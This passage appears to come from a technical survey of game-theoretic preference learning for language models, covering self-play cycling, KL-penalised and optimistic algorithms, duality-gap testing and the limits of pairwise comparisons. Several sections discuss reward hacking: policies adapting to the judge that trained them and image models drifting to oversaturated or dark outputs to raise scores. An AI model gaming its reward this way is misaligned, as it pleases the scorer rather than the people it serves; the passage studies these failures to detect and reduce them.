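The multipliers average 1.0059, so log Z is 0.0059 and the divergence rises from 0.148 to 0.154. A gains probability because it does best against the current policy, although its probability is lower at the equilibrium.

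For small steps, log Z is roughly η²/2 times the variance of C(a, π). Halving the step size cuts the drift per step to a quarter but only doubles the number of steps needed to travel the same distance, so the total drift roughly halves. In the continuous-time limit, the drift vanishes and the divergence stays constant. With three answers, the policies at a given divergence form a closed loop around the equilibrium, and training moves the policy around this loop forever.

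With larger steps, the loop becomes an outward spiral. Near the ten judges' equilibrium, a lap takes about 41 steps when the step size η is 1, and the divergence grows 2.6-fold per lap. When η is 0.1, a lap takes about 406 steps and the divergence grows by 10%.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that many other learning rules circle in the same way. Under these rules, players continuously adjust towards whatever would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty that keeps their choices mixed. If some equilibrium uses every option, play from nearly every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point again and again. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant, like the divergence above. It also shows that the motion preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a region of starting points can't shrink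 to a single point. If the equilibria leave some options out, the players abandon those options and then keep shifting among the rest. The players can converge only if there is a single equilibrium and it involves no mixing, which for comparisons means a clear winner.

The outward spiral is just as general. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play in discrete steps moves towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. This holds even if the steps shrink over time or the players use other penalties. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) showed in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* that random sampling doesn't prevent this either when learning rates are fixed.

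Near the boundary, the policy gives almost always the same answer for long stretches. Suppose it nearly always gives A, and the probability of C has fallen to one in a million. C beats A by 0.2, so C needs about 69 steps of size 1 to become as likely as A. A language model learns only from answers it samples, so if it never samples C, it gets no signal that C beats A. Training then stops at A and looks as if it has converged, although six of the ten judges prefer C.

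### Averaging the policies

Although the policy never settles, its average over the whole run does, and the same equation proves it. The equation holds for any fixed policy q in place of p*. Add it up over T steps, and use the facts that a divergence can't be negative and that log Z is never more than η²/2. The result is

C(q, average policy) ≤ KL(q ‖ first policy) / (ηT) + η/2.

If training starts from equal probabilities for n answers, the divergence on the right is at most log n, and the best step size reduces the whole bound to √(2 log n / T). For the ten judges, after 1,000 steps no policy can win more than 52.3% of comparisons with the average policy. Making the margin above 50% ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps.

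Swamy and colleagues prove a general convergence result for their algorithm, SPO. An algorithm's regret, Reg(T), is the amount by which the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored it over T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average policy approaches the equilibrium, with an error of at most 2Reg(T)/T.

The drawback is that the average policy isn't a single network, so a developer has to save the policies from training and pick one at random for each question. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 saved policies would need about 16 terabytes. Swamy and colleagues point out that, in theory, one policy can reproduce the mixture by averaging the saved policies' probabilities. But averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't average their probabilities, so the developer would have to train another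 network to imitate the mixture, which adds errors.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, observe that language-model training often has only about three rounds, so storing every policy is feasible. But with so few rounds, the guarantee is worthless. Their bound on the gap for ordinary self-play is 4√D/√T, where T is the number of rounds and D is the largest possible divergence from the starting policy. The gap can never exceed 1, and with three rounds the bound is below 1 only if D is below 0.19. For a language model, D is enormous, because many possible answers start with almost no probability.

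### Adding a KL penalty

Another way to stop the spiral is to charge each player for moving away from a reference policy. In the game that Munos and colleagues use, the first player's payoff is

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, and that their algorithm, Nash-MD, reaches it. Each step of Nash-MD starts from π_mix, the mixture of the current and reference policies described in the last section, with β set to ητ. It applies a multiplicative update to this mixture, using the mixture as the opponent as well:

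π_new(a) ∝ π_mix(a) · e^(η · P(a beats π_mix)).

If π*_τ is the equilibrium of the penalised game, then

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_new) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π) + 2η².

The term 2η² allows for the drift that made plain self-play spiral outwards, and the factor 1 − ητ reflects the pull of the penalty, which reduces the divergence. The pull is proportional to η and the drift to η², so the pull outweighs the drift when the steps are small enough. With a step size of 2/[τ(t + 2)] at step t, the divergence after T steps is at most 8/[τ²(T + 1)]. This bound applies to the last policy, so there is no need to store the earlier ones.

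The price is that training heads for the equilibrium of a different game. For the ten judges, with a reference that gives all three answers equally often, the trade-off looks like this:

| τ | Penalised equilibrium (A, B, C) | Best opponent's win rate | Steps that guarantee a divergence of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35%, 31%, 34% | 56.0% | 800 |
| 0.1 | 39%, 17%, 44% | 52.1% | 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 22%, 18%, 60% | 50.4% | 8,000,000 |

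A strong penalty makes training settle quickly but leaves the policy close to the reference. With a weak penalty, the target is nearly right, but training is guaranteed to settle only after millions of steps. These step counts come from a worst-case bound, so real training may need far fewer.

The changed target matters if the developer adds the penalty only to stop the cycling, because some opponents can beat the resulting policy. It is not a drawback for a developer who wants to stay near the reference anyway because the preference model is more reliable there.

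Nash-MD is also hard to carry out exactly with a language model. Sampling from the mixture requires normalising its probabilities over all complete answers, and there are far too many of them. Munos and colleagues therefore sample from an approximation, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues object that nobody has shown how this approximation affects the guarantee.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* by sampling both answers from the current policy. Their method, INPO, also pulls the policy towards the reference at every step. Its squared loss needs only the winner of each pair, whereas SPPO has to estimate each answer's win rate, and estimating one win rate to within 0.1 can take more than 100 comparisons. The winners are enough because the loss is smallest when the policy matches the average of the labels, and for pairs from the current policy,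 that average gives the right difference in win rates.

After T rounds, the divergence of INPO's last policy from the penalised equilibrium is at most 32c²/[τ²(T + 1)], where c is at least 1 and grows if the policy's probabilities can differ more from the reference policy's. This bound is at least four times Nash-MD's. After three rounds with a model based on LLaMA-3-8B, INPO had a 42.6% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 32.8% for SPPO and 28.5% for iterated DPO. The bound is too loose to explain that improvement, because it is still at least 8/τ² after three rounds.

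### Moving the reference

A developer can get the stability of the penalty without its bias by solving the penalised game, making the solution the new reference, and repeating. The equilibrium π of the penalised game satisfies

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · e^(C(a, π)/(2τ)).

This looks like a multiplicative update from π_ref, except that the comparisons are with the new policy and not the old one. That difference reverses the drift. When every answer ties with the original equilibrium p*, the divergence becomes

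KL(p* ‖ π) = KL(p* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

so any move brings the policy closer. For the ten judges, with τ at 0.1 and equal probabilities at the start, the divergence falls from 0.148 to 0.082, 0.053 and 0.034 over the first three games. Plain self-play fails because it responds to a policy that it is in the middle of leaving.

Two groups have built this idea into language-model training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the reference a magnet. Each update raises the win rate, subject to penalties for distance from the magnet and from the previous policy. With a fixed magnet and a small enough step size η, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step, where α is the magnet's strength. This is called linear convergence because the logarithm of the error falls in a straight line. Wang and colleagues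 also prove that if the solution to each penalised game becomes the next magnet, each new magnet is closer to the equilibrium of the original game than the last. In practice they can't tell when a game is solved, so they replace the magnet after a set number of steps.

They tested the method by training Gemma-2B to give safer answers. A separate model scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores being safer. The score fell from 6.37 to −11.38 over three rounds of self-play, but only to −4.18 when the model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play. Keeping the magnet fixed also gave worse results. Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B's average score on six general benchmarks only from 33.2 to 34.0.

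*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) uses INPO to solve each penalised game and then moves the reference. It proves that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, even if INPO solves each penalised game only approximately. The theorem requires an equilibrium that uses every answer the starting policy can give. Language models don't meet this condition, because they give some probability to almost any string of words, including nonsense that no equilibrium would contain.

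The experiments compared COMAL with INPO and with repeated rounds of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Training ran for 18 rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5-7B model, with the reference model updated every six rounds. The judge was an equal mixture of two reward models.

| COMAL's result | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against repeated IPO | 60.3% | 56.9% |
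| Win rate against INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| AlpacaEval (repeated IPO in brackets) | 53.5 (50.6) | 42.2 (42.9) |
| Arena-Hard (repeated IPO in brackets) | 41.3 (43.8) | 63.0 (64.5) |

The Qwen comparison is cleaner than the Llama one because all three methods stayed stable with the same penalty. On Llama, repeated IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply in the seventh round, so Liu and colleagues used the best earlier versions of both, and they gave COMAL a stronger penalty from that round on. The win rates come from the judge that supplied the training signal. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use GPT-4 as the judge, COMAL has no consistent advantage over repeated IPO.

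### Looking one step ahead

Solving a whole game before each update to the reference policy takes a lot of computation. Extragradient methods approximate the same effect with two steps. The first is a trial step, which shows roughly where the policy is heading. The second starts again from the original policy but uses comparisons with the trial policy.

For the ten judges, the trial step from equal probabilities again gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.379, 0.290 and 0.331. Against that policy, A averages 0.108, B −0.161 and C 0.018. Updating the original policy with these averages gives 0.373, 0.285 and 0.341. The divergence falls from 0.148 to 0.143, whereas the ordinary update raised it to 0.154.

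Optimistic methods save the extra comparisons by guessing the next reward from the trend. They replace C(a, π_t) in the multiplicative update with

2C(a, π_t) − C(a, π_{t−1}).

If an answer's reward has just risen by 0.05, the optimistic update adds another 0.05 as a prediction of the next rise. In a cycle, this lets the policy turn before it overshoots. Near the ten judges' equilibrium, with η at 0.5, an ordinary step raises the divergence by about 0.6% and an optimistic step lowers it by about 0.6%.

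Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, introduced the optimistic multiplicative update and proved that its last policy converges if the equilibrium is unique, but they gave no rate. Later researchers proved linear convergence, though the number of steps could be extremely large. In December 2025, Chen, Zhou and colleagues, in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved a much better bound that also allows for several equilibria. The older bound on the time before fast convergence begins contains the factor n^(4/ε), where n is the number of answers and ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. For the ten judges, this factor is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The new bound replaces it with 1/ε⁶, which is 15,625, but also has other factors that depend on the game.

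Their theorem requires an equilibrium that uses every available answer. Adding a single bad answer to the ten judges' list breaks this condition, because the equilibrium would never include it. Real lists consist mostly of such answers. If the equilibrium is unique, the older proofs still apply, but their bounds are much weaker.

Chen and colleagues compare how many steps different methods need to reach a duality gap of at most δ. The gap measures by how much the best opponent can beat a policy, and is 0 at the equilibrium. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

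| Method | Steps | Does the guarantee cover the last policy? |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/δ² | No, only the average |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | 1/δ² | Yes |
| Optimistic self-play (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) | 1/δ | No, only the average |
| Extragradient preference optimisation | 1/δ | Yes |
| Optimistic multiplicative update | log(1/δ) | Yes, if an equilibrium uses every answer |

For a gap of 0.01, these expressions come to 10,000, 100 and about 5. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also have a linear guarantee for the last policy of their optimistic method, but it assumes a unique equilibrium.

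Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Yang Cai, Gabriele Farina and others that the last policy of many optimistic methods can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two options. This is consistent with the linear rate, because the speed of that rate depends on the game. The two-option examples aren't preference games, because in a preference game with two answers, one beats the other or they tie.

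### Tests where the equilibrium is known

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on three options, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. The equilibrium gives a and c 36% each and b 27%. Repeated DPO, repeated IPO and SPPO all circled the equilibrium and moved away from it. INPO settled, but at the penalised equilibrium, so its gap stopped shrinking. Only COMAL reached the original equilibrium.

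Chen and colleagues ran a broader test on random games. For games with 10 options, they stored each probability separately, and for games with 100 options, they used a neural network to produce the probabilities. The optimistic multiplicative update converged at a linear rate in all the 10-option games. It also did best with neural networks, although its gap was noisy. Methods with a KL penalty stalled at a gap that depended on the strength of the penalty. For one of these methods, the average policy and the last policy behaved very differently.

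In tests by Chen and colleagues, SPPO, magnetic preference optimisation and the optimistic method of Zhang, Yu and colleagues all failed to converge, even after an extensive search for good settings. Each method has to solve a smaller optimisation problem at every step, and the tests allowed only ten gradient steps for it. Chen and colleagues suspect that this was too few, but these three methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. Magnetic preference optimisation has a guarantee that its last policy converges, but it can still fail when the smaller problem is solved badly.

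Chen and colleagues tested the method with the strongest convergence theorem on a network that chooses among 100 options, which is much simpler than a language model. They lacked the resources to repeat the test on a language model.

### Learning the comparisons while playing

Most of these theorems assume that the algorithm can look up exact win rates. In practice it has to estimate them from individual comparisons, and the answers it samples determine which comparisons it gets.

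Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that this can stop INPO from learning anything useful. In their example, with n samples per round for T rounds, INPO makes no real progress with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)).

With τ at 0.1 this is not an obstacle, since the right side is at most about 12. With τ at 0.01, INPO has at least a 50% chance of still being stuck after 9 billion samples. It gets stuck for the same reason the policy got stuck at A. The policy almost never samples the answers that would reveal its weakness, and drawing more samples from the same policy hardly helps.

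Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation, trains a second policy to look for opponents in parts of the game that the data cover poorly. It compares this explorer's answers with answers from earlier policies. To keep exploration from destabilising the main policy, it also adds a term that makes that policy more likely to repeat its recent answers. These changes remove the exponential dependence on 1/τ. A second algorithm keeps total regret to the order of log T, but needs extra optimisation steps that would be hard to carry out for a large model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Nan and colleagues used a version with a simplified explorer, which did better than the other methods they tested with the same amount of computation.

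Noise in the comparisons is less of an obstacle in theory. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, September 2026) considers players who see both options played but only one noisy result per round. This matches preference learning, where the developer knows both answers and gets a single judgment. Zhang's algorithm plays a weighted average of the policies it is learning and a safe policy from the previous phase, and each phase halves the guaranteed gap. With d options, the gap after t rounds is at most about √(d/t), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general. The best earlier result here was d²/√t. For 1,000 options, the new bound reduces the number of rounds needed to guarantee the same gap by a factor of about a billion.

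The constants are still far too large for practical use. With three options and a 10% chance of failure allowed, the first phase takes more than 7 million rounds and guarantees only that the gap is at most 1. In the ten judges' game, the gap on the same scale is only 0.27 at the start, when both players choose at random. The dependence on d also rules out treating every possible answer from a language model as a separate option.

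### What carries over to neural networks

The averaging theorem makes the fewest assumptions about how the policies arise. If a sequence of policies has low regret, its average is close to the equilibrium, whether the policies come from a table of probabilities or a neural network. But nobody has proved that training a large network by gradient descent keeps regret low, and measuring regret would require finding the best fixed policy in hindsight.

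The guarantees for Nash-MD, INPO and the optimistic multiplicative update assume that each update sets every answer's probability exactly. A neural network can't do this, because changing its weights to favour one answer also changes the probabilities of others. However, the right policy is the only minimum of INPO's loss, so INPO's guarantee would still hold if the network could represent that policy and training found it with unlimited data. COMAL's theorem, by contrast, allows errors in solving each game as long as the policy makes enough progress.

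Nan and colleagues address limited networks most directly. Their guarantee covers any finite set of policies that contains the ideal next policy at almost every step. This is more realistic than assuming that a policy can set a separate probability for every answer, but they still assume that the algorithm can find the best policy in the set.

These gaps make it hard to interpret what happens in language-model training. When repeated IPO and INPO got worse in the seventh round on Llama, Liu and colleagues blamed the model's extensive earlier training, not a cycle in the comparisons. Runs of three or four rounds are usually too short to show whether a policy would circle, because a developer would see small, steady gains both when the policy is approaching an equilibrium and when it is starting to circle one.

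## Testing how close a trained policy is to the equilibrium

Short training runs and theorems about exact updates don't show whether a trained network is close to the equilibrium, so the developer has to test it. The training curve doesn't help because, as Nan and colleagues note, every policy wins exactly half the time against itself. Tournament rewards have a similar problem, because each output competes with others from a policy that keeps changing. Yang and colleagues therefore use their reward curve only to check that the reward computation works, and measure progress on a separate benchmark.

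Beating the previous version doesn't show that a policy is close to the equilibrium either. If the policy trained on the ten judges' comparisons moves from always A to always C and then to always B, each new version beats the one before it 60% of the time, but the third loses to the first 80% of the time.

### The duality gap

The duality gap measures how badly the best possible opponent can beat a policy π:

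DualGap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ beats π) − min over π″ of P(π beats π″).

The opponent that wins most against π is also the one π does worst against, so if that opponent's win rate is w, the gap is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. Mixing answers only averages their results, so it is enough to try each single answer:

| Policy | Win rate of A against it | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
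| Always A | 50% | 20% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Equal probabilities | 56.7% | 43.3% | 50% | 0.133 |
| Equilibrium (20% A, 20% B, 60% C) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) calls a policy ε-approximate if its gap is at most ε. If a policy's gap is 0.1, no opponent beats it more than 55% of the time. Some papers report exploitability instead, which can be on a different scale. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the two players' exploitabilities to get the gap, while *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages over the players, which would give 0.1 for "always A". Using payoffs from −1 to 1 instead of win probabilities doubles every figure.

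A single measurement of the gap can be small even when training hasn't settled. If training starts from equal probabilities and circles the ten judges' equilibrium in very small steps, the KL divergence stays at 0.148 but the gap swings between about 0.03 and 0.20. A small gap is still useful, because the policy is hard to beat at that moment and the developer can stop training there.

The gap also depends on whether the developer measures it in the penalised game or the original one. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the ten judges' penalised equilibrium has a gap of 0 in the penalised game, but an opponent with no penalty beats it 56% of the time, so its gap in the original game is 0.12. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* allows an unrestricted opponent for every question, even when the policy is penalised, and averages the results over the test questions.

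### Bounding the gap from below

Finding the best opponent for a language model means finding, for each question, the answer that does best against everything the model might say. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, which is too many to try.

Any particular opponent π′ still gives a lower bound:

DualGap(π) ≥ 2 · P(π′ beats π) − 1.

If someone finds an opponent that beats the policy 60% of the time, the gap is at least 0.2. If the best opponent found so far wins 50% of the time, the gap could still be any size, because a better opponent may exist.

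The natural way to find a strong opponent is to freeze the policy and train a new agent to beat it. This is ordinary reinforcement learning because the frozen policy no longer changes. *NashPG* (2025) computed exploitability exactly for two small poker games by working through every situation a player can face. For larger games, it trained a new opponent against each frozen checkpoint and also compared policies in direct matches. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) likewise trained opponents against frozen checkpoints of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, the trained opponents' reward dropped to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced checkpoints, so Solly had become harder to exploit but still had weaknesses.

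A developer who tries several opponents should test the best one again on new questions. The highest of several noisy win rates is likely to be too high, which would make the supposed lower bound an overestimate.

### Checks to run

The first check is to play all the saved checkpoints against each other. Ten checkpoints need 45 matches, and with 1,000 comparisons per match, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If all the checkpoints were equally good, about two of the 45 results would still fall outside that margin by chance, and about a quarter of the 120 triples would form cycles. A cycle therefore matters only if each win in it is clear and happens again on new questions.

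The next check is to play the policy against opponents that were not used in training, including one trained to beat the final policy. A fixed panel of outside models takes less compute, but *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' flaws.

After that, a second judge should repeat the most important matches, since a policy can learn to score well with the judge that trained it without doing as well with others. The developer should also sample many answers to each question at every checkpoint and record their length and how much they vary. In the 2024 version of COMAL, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 42 rounds and played its checkpoints against the best ones from seven methods. Repeated IPO improved fastest at first but fell behind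 after one pass through the data, while its outputs quickly grew longer.

Finally, some tasks allow a direct measurement, such as whether a program passes its tests or a spacecraft lands. This is the only check of quality here that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

The results fit together roughly as follows:

| What is happening | Matches between checkpoints | Variety of answers | New opponent trained against the last checkpoint |
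|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Later checkpoints beat all earlier ones | Can rise or fall | Wins by less as training goes on |
| Cycling | Checkpoints beat recent versions but clearly lose to some older ones | Favourite answers disappear and return | Wins clearly |
| Collapse to one answer | Late checkpoints tie with one another | Very low, and stays low | Wins clearly, unless that answer beats all others |
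| Noise | Small wins that change direction on new questions | Steady | Depends on the policy |

A policy that has collapsed to one answer is easy to mistake for one that has reached the equilibrium. If the policy always answers A, its late checkpoints tie with each other, just as they would at the equilibrium. The problem shows up only against an opponent that answers C, which beats A. However, low variety does not prove that training failed, because always giving the same answer is correct when that answer beats all the others.

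Cycling and collapse can also happen together. In Liu and colleagues' test with three options, each round of repeated DPO produced a policy that chose one option almost every time. A different option then beat that one in the next round's comparisons, and the policy switched to it. Every checkpoint looked collapsed, although the run as a whole was cycling.

### Reading a payoff table

Munos and colleagues played 14 summarising policies against each other, with PaLM 2 as the judge and 2,000 samples per match. β again sets how closely the training opponent resembled the starting policy. The table shows how often the policy in each row beat the one in each column. The last column gives a lower bound on each policy's gap, based on its heaviest loss to any of the other 13.

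| | Starting policy | Reward model | Self-play | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | Gap at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (RLHF) | 99.0% | – | 51.1% | 40.2% | 48.1% | 43.9% | 0.20 |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – | 40.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% | 0.18 |
| β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% | – | 57.5% | 53.0% | 0 |
| β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% | 42.5% | – | 48.7% | 0.15 |
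| β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% | 47.0% | 51.3% | – | 0.06 |
| Trained against the starting policy (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 16.3% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 0.70 |

Win rate against the starting policy is a poor measure of closeness to the equilibrium, because the first five policies all beat the starting policy at least 98% of the time. This measure would rank the reward-model policy first, although that policy clearly loses to two of the others. The best evidence in a payoff table is a row with no result below 50%, and only the β = 0.125 policy has one. It beat all 13 other policies, so it is the equilibrium of a game in which players may choose only from these 14. A new opponent could still beat it, even though its lower bound is 0.

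The margin of error is about 2.3 points per match, or 0.05 on the gap. The three mixtures with β from 0.125 to 0.375 did best, but the one with β = 0.25 beat the reward-model policy and the self-play policy by less than the margin. The full table also contains two cycles of three policies. In one, the reward-model policy beats self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beats a policy averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and that policy beats the reward-model policy 51.0% of the time. Every win in both cycles is within the margin, so the cycles are probably noise.

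Self-play beat the reward-model policy 74.1% of the time on the measure used in training, but only 48.9% of the time when PaLM 2 was the judge. For β = 0.125, the win rate fell from 76.9% to 59.8%. Part of the drop may come from the KL penalty, which the training measure includes. But the game-based policies also had an advantage on that measure because it used the preference model they were trained with, while the reward-model policy had learned from a different model.

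Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy trained against the fixed starting policy did badly because of "preference hacking", meaning that it adapted too closely to the preference model and that one opponent. But even according to the training judge, it beat the starting policy less often than any other trained policy did (93.3%, against at least 96.5%). If it had successfully exploited that judge, it should have had the highest figure, so weak training is a better explanation.

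This policy was trained to find the best response to the starting policy, and by itself it would put the starting policy's gap at 0.89 or more. The reward-model policy was trained for a different purpose, but it raises that bound to 0.98. Training an opponent can therefore miss the best response, so one failed attempt to beat a policy is weak evidence that the policy is hard to beat.

Because the learned models and settings differed, Munos and colleagues did not claim that the game-based methods were better than the reward-model baseline. The preference model agreed with people on about 78% of the test pairs and the reward model on about 76%. The KL penalty was 0.05 for the baseline and 0.008 for the game-based methods, and their reward scales also differed.

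### What recent papers measure

Later papers define the duality gap and prove bounds on it, but test language models mostly with win rates. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, computed the gap of the penalised game for small sets of options. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, they picked each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference policy, then compared the methods' checkpoints head to head. Magnetic preference optimisation did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference (70% to 72%, compared with 73%), but won 51% to 54% of their direct matches. This shows only that a ranking can depend on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues call the result non-transitive, but it isn't a cycle, because both methods beat the reference and magnetic preference optimisation beats Nash-MD. All the methods in their table fit a single ranking.

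Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, look for the equilibrium without any training. Their method, Best-of-Nash, samples N answers to a question from a base model, has a preference model compare every pair, and solves the resulting game exactly. It then picks an answer at random with the equilibrium probabilities. They prove that

DualGap ≤ 3 · ε · K,

where ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the preference model's win probabilities, and K works out as 1 divided by the probability of the base model's least likely answer. With three equally likely answers and an error of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.45. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

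For a real language model, K is so large that the bound is useless. The theorem also requires N to be at least 4K · log(2/ε). With the 64 samples used in the main experiments and an error of 0.05, the theorem would apply only if every possible answer had a probability of at least 23%.

The experiments instead used a separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to compare the chosen answers with reference answers for 100 questions from each dataset, showing each pair in both orders. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries and from 44.1% to 68.8% on general helpfulness. A win rate against one fixed answer can't show that the method gets closer to the equilibrium, although Hosseini and colleagues take the rise with more samples as confirmation that it does. For example, if the reference answer were B, "always A" would win 80% of the ten judges' comparisons, while the equilibrium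 would win only 50%.

The evidence for image generators has the same limitation. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion by self-play. For each prompt, the model made eight images, five automatic scorers ranked them, and training used the images with the best and worst average ranks. The researchers measured how often the same five scorers scored the new model's images higher than the original model's. For the larger model, SDXL, the average was 77.0% on one set of prompts, compared with 72.0% for DPO with newly generated images. But CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, scored the new model's images higher only 45.8% of the time. Without an independent judge, the evaluation can't show whether the images improved or the model just adapted better to the scorers.

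None of these experiments measures the gap for a full-size language or image model, or trains an opponent to beat the finished policy. One likely reason is the compute required. In the summarising experiment, the policy trained against the starting policy took 10,000 steps, as many as each of the others, so a single attempt to bound the gap can take as much training as the policy it tests.

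## Whether comparisons cure an unreliable reward

A policy with a duality gap of zero is unbeatable only according to the judge that made the comparisons. If the judge prefers the wrong behavior, the equilibrium policy will be wrong in the same way. Developers turned to comparisons because they couldn't trust the rewards they wrote or the scores people gave. Whether comparisons solve this problem depends on why the reward is unreliable.

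The section on collecting comparisons modelled a rater's score as quality plus a habit plus random error. A fuller version is

S(a) = k · [q(a) + b(a)] + h + e,

where q(a), h and e are those three parts, k is how widely the judge spreads the marks, and b(a) is a bias that depends on the outcome itself, such as a bonus for long answers. Comparing still cancels h. Keeping only the winner makes k irrelevant too, unless the marks are so close together that random errors decide the result. But b(a) stays in unless both outcomes get the same bonus.

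The formula leaves out two other problems. The judge may be unable to see something that affects quality, and counting wins creates a second problem by ignoring how much better each winner was. Comparisons help when nobody can write the reward down, or when scores are noisy or badly scaled. They do little about a consistent bias or a fact the judge can't see.

### When nobody can write the reward down

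Amodei and colleagues spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the simulated backflip. Their one-line formula rewards backward rotation, especially when the robot is high off the ground, but has no term for how the robot lands. It produced backflips, but the researchers found them much less elegant than the ones trained on about 900 comparisons. They were judging their own method by their own taste, though few people would expect one line of code to capture elegance. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

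Written criteria don't always make raters agree. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. It cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating chatbot responses, even with a shared and calibrated scoring guide.

Grades, like comparisons, would spare the developer from writing a formula, so the main benefit comes from using human judgement in any form. Either way, a learned model usually replaces the formula, and that model can contain errors that nobody wrote or knows about.

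### When scores are noisy or badly scaled

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, studied badly scaled scores in image generation. They used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with a reward model scoring eight images for each prompt. As in agent training, the scores bunch together, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies tiny gaps. Scores of 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13 lead to the same update as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues call this magnification an "illusory advantage".

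In the paper's experiments, the reward kept rising while the images got worse. With the reward model HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. With another, UnifiedReward, they gradually became unnaturally dark.

As a remedy, *Pref-GRPO* has a judge compare eight images two at a time and rewards each image with the share of the other seven that it beats. This raised the score on UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow their prompts, from 63.62 to 69.46. But it changed both the format and the judge, so the researchers ran a control that kept UnifiedReward as the judge and converted its scores into win rates for training.

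| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| The same scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is "the key stabilizing factor". Their sample images give this some support, because converting the scores visibly reduced the drift towards darkness. But the conversion produced only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench (12%) and 0.85 of the 3.25 points gained on GenEval (26%). The rest came with a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which also made 28 judgements per group instead of 8.

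Their explanation is also incomplete. They argue that win rates help by spreading out more than scores do, but their algorithm divides win rates by the standard deviation too, which cancels the extra spread. If eight images have a strict order, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. After normalisation, the best image always gets an advantage of 1.53, whether the images are almost identical or completely different.

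The conversion does change the reward for standing out. With raw scores, one image far ahead of seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65. With win rates, the size of its lead no longer matters, so an image that is much darker than the rest gains no more than one that is slightly darker. That would slow the drift but not reverse it, because an image that UnifiedReward scores highest for its darkness also has the highest win rate.

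When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise judge's verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. An image that would have won with probability P then wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8P, so the expected order of the images stays the same and the errors partly average out. The test shows that the method tolerates random errors, but not what happens when every error favours the same style.

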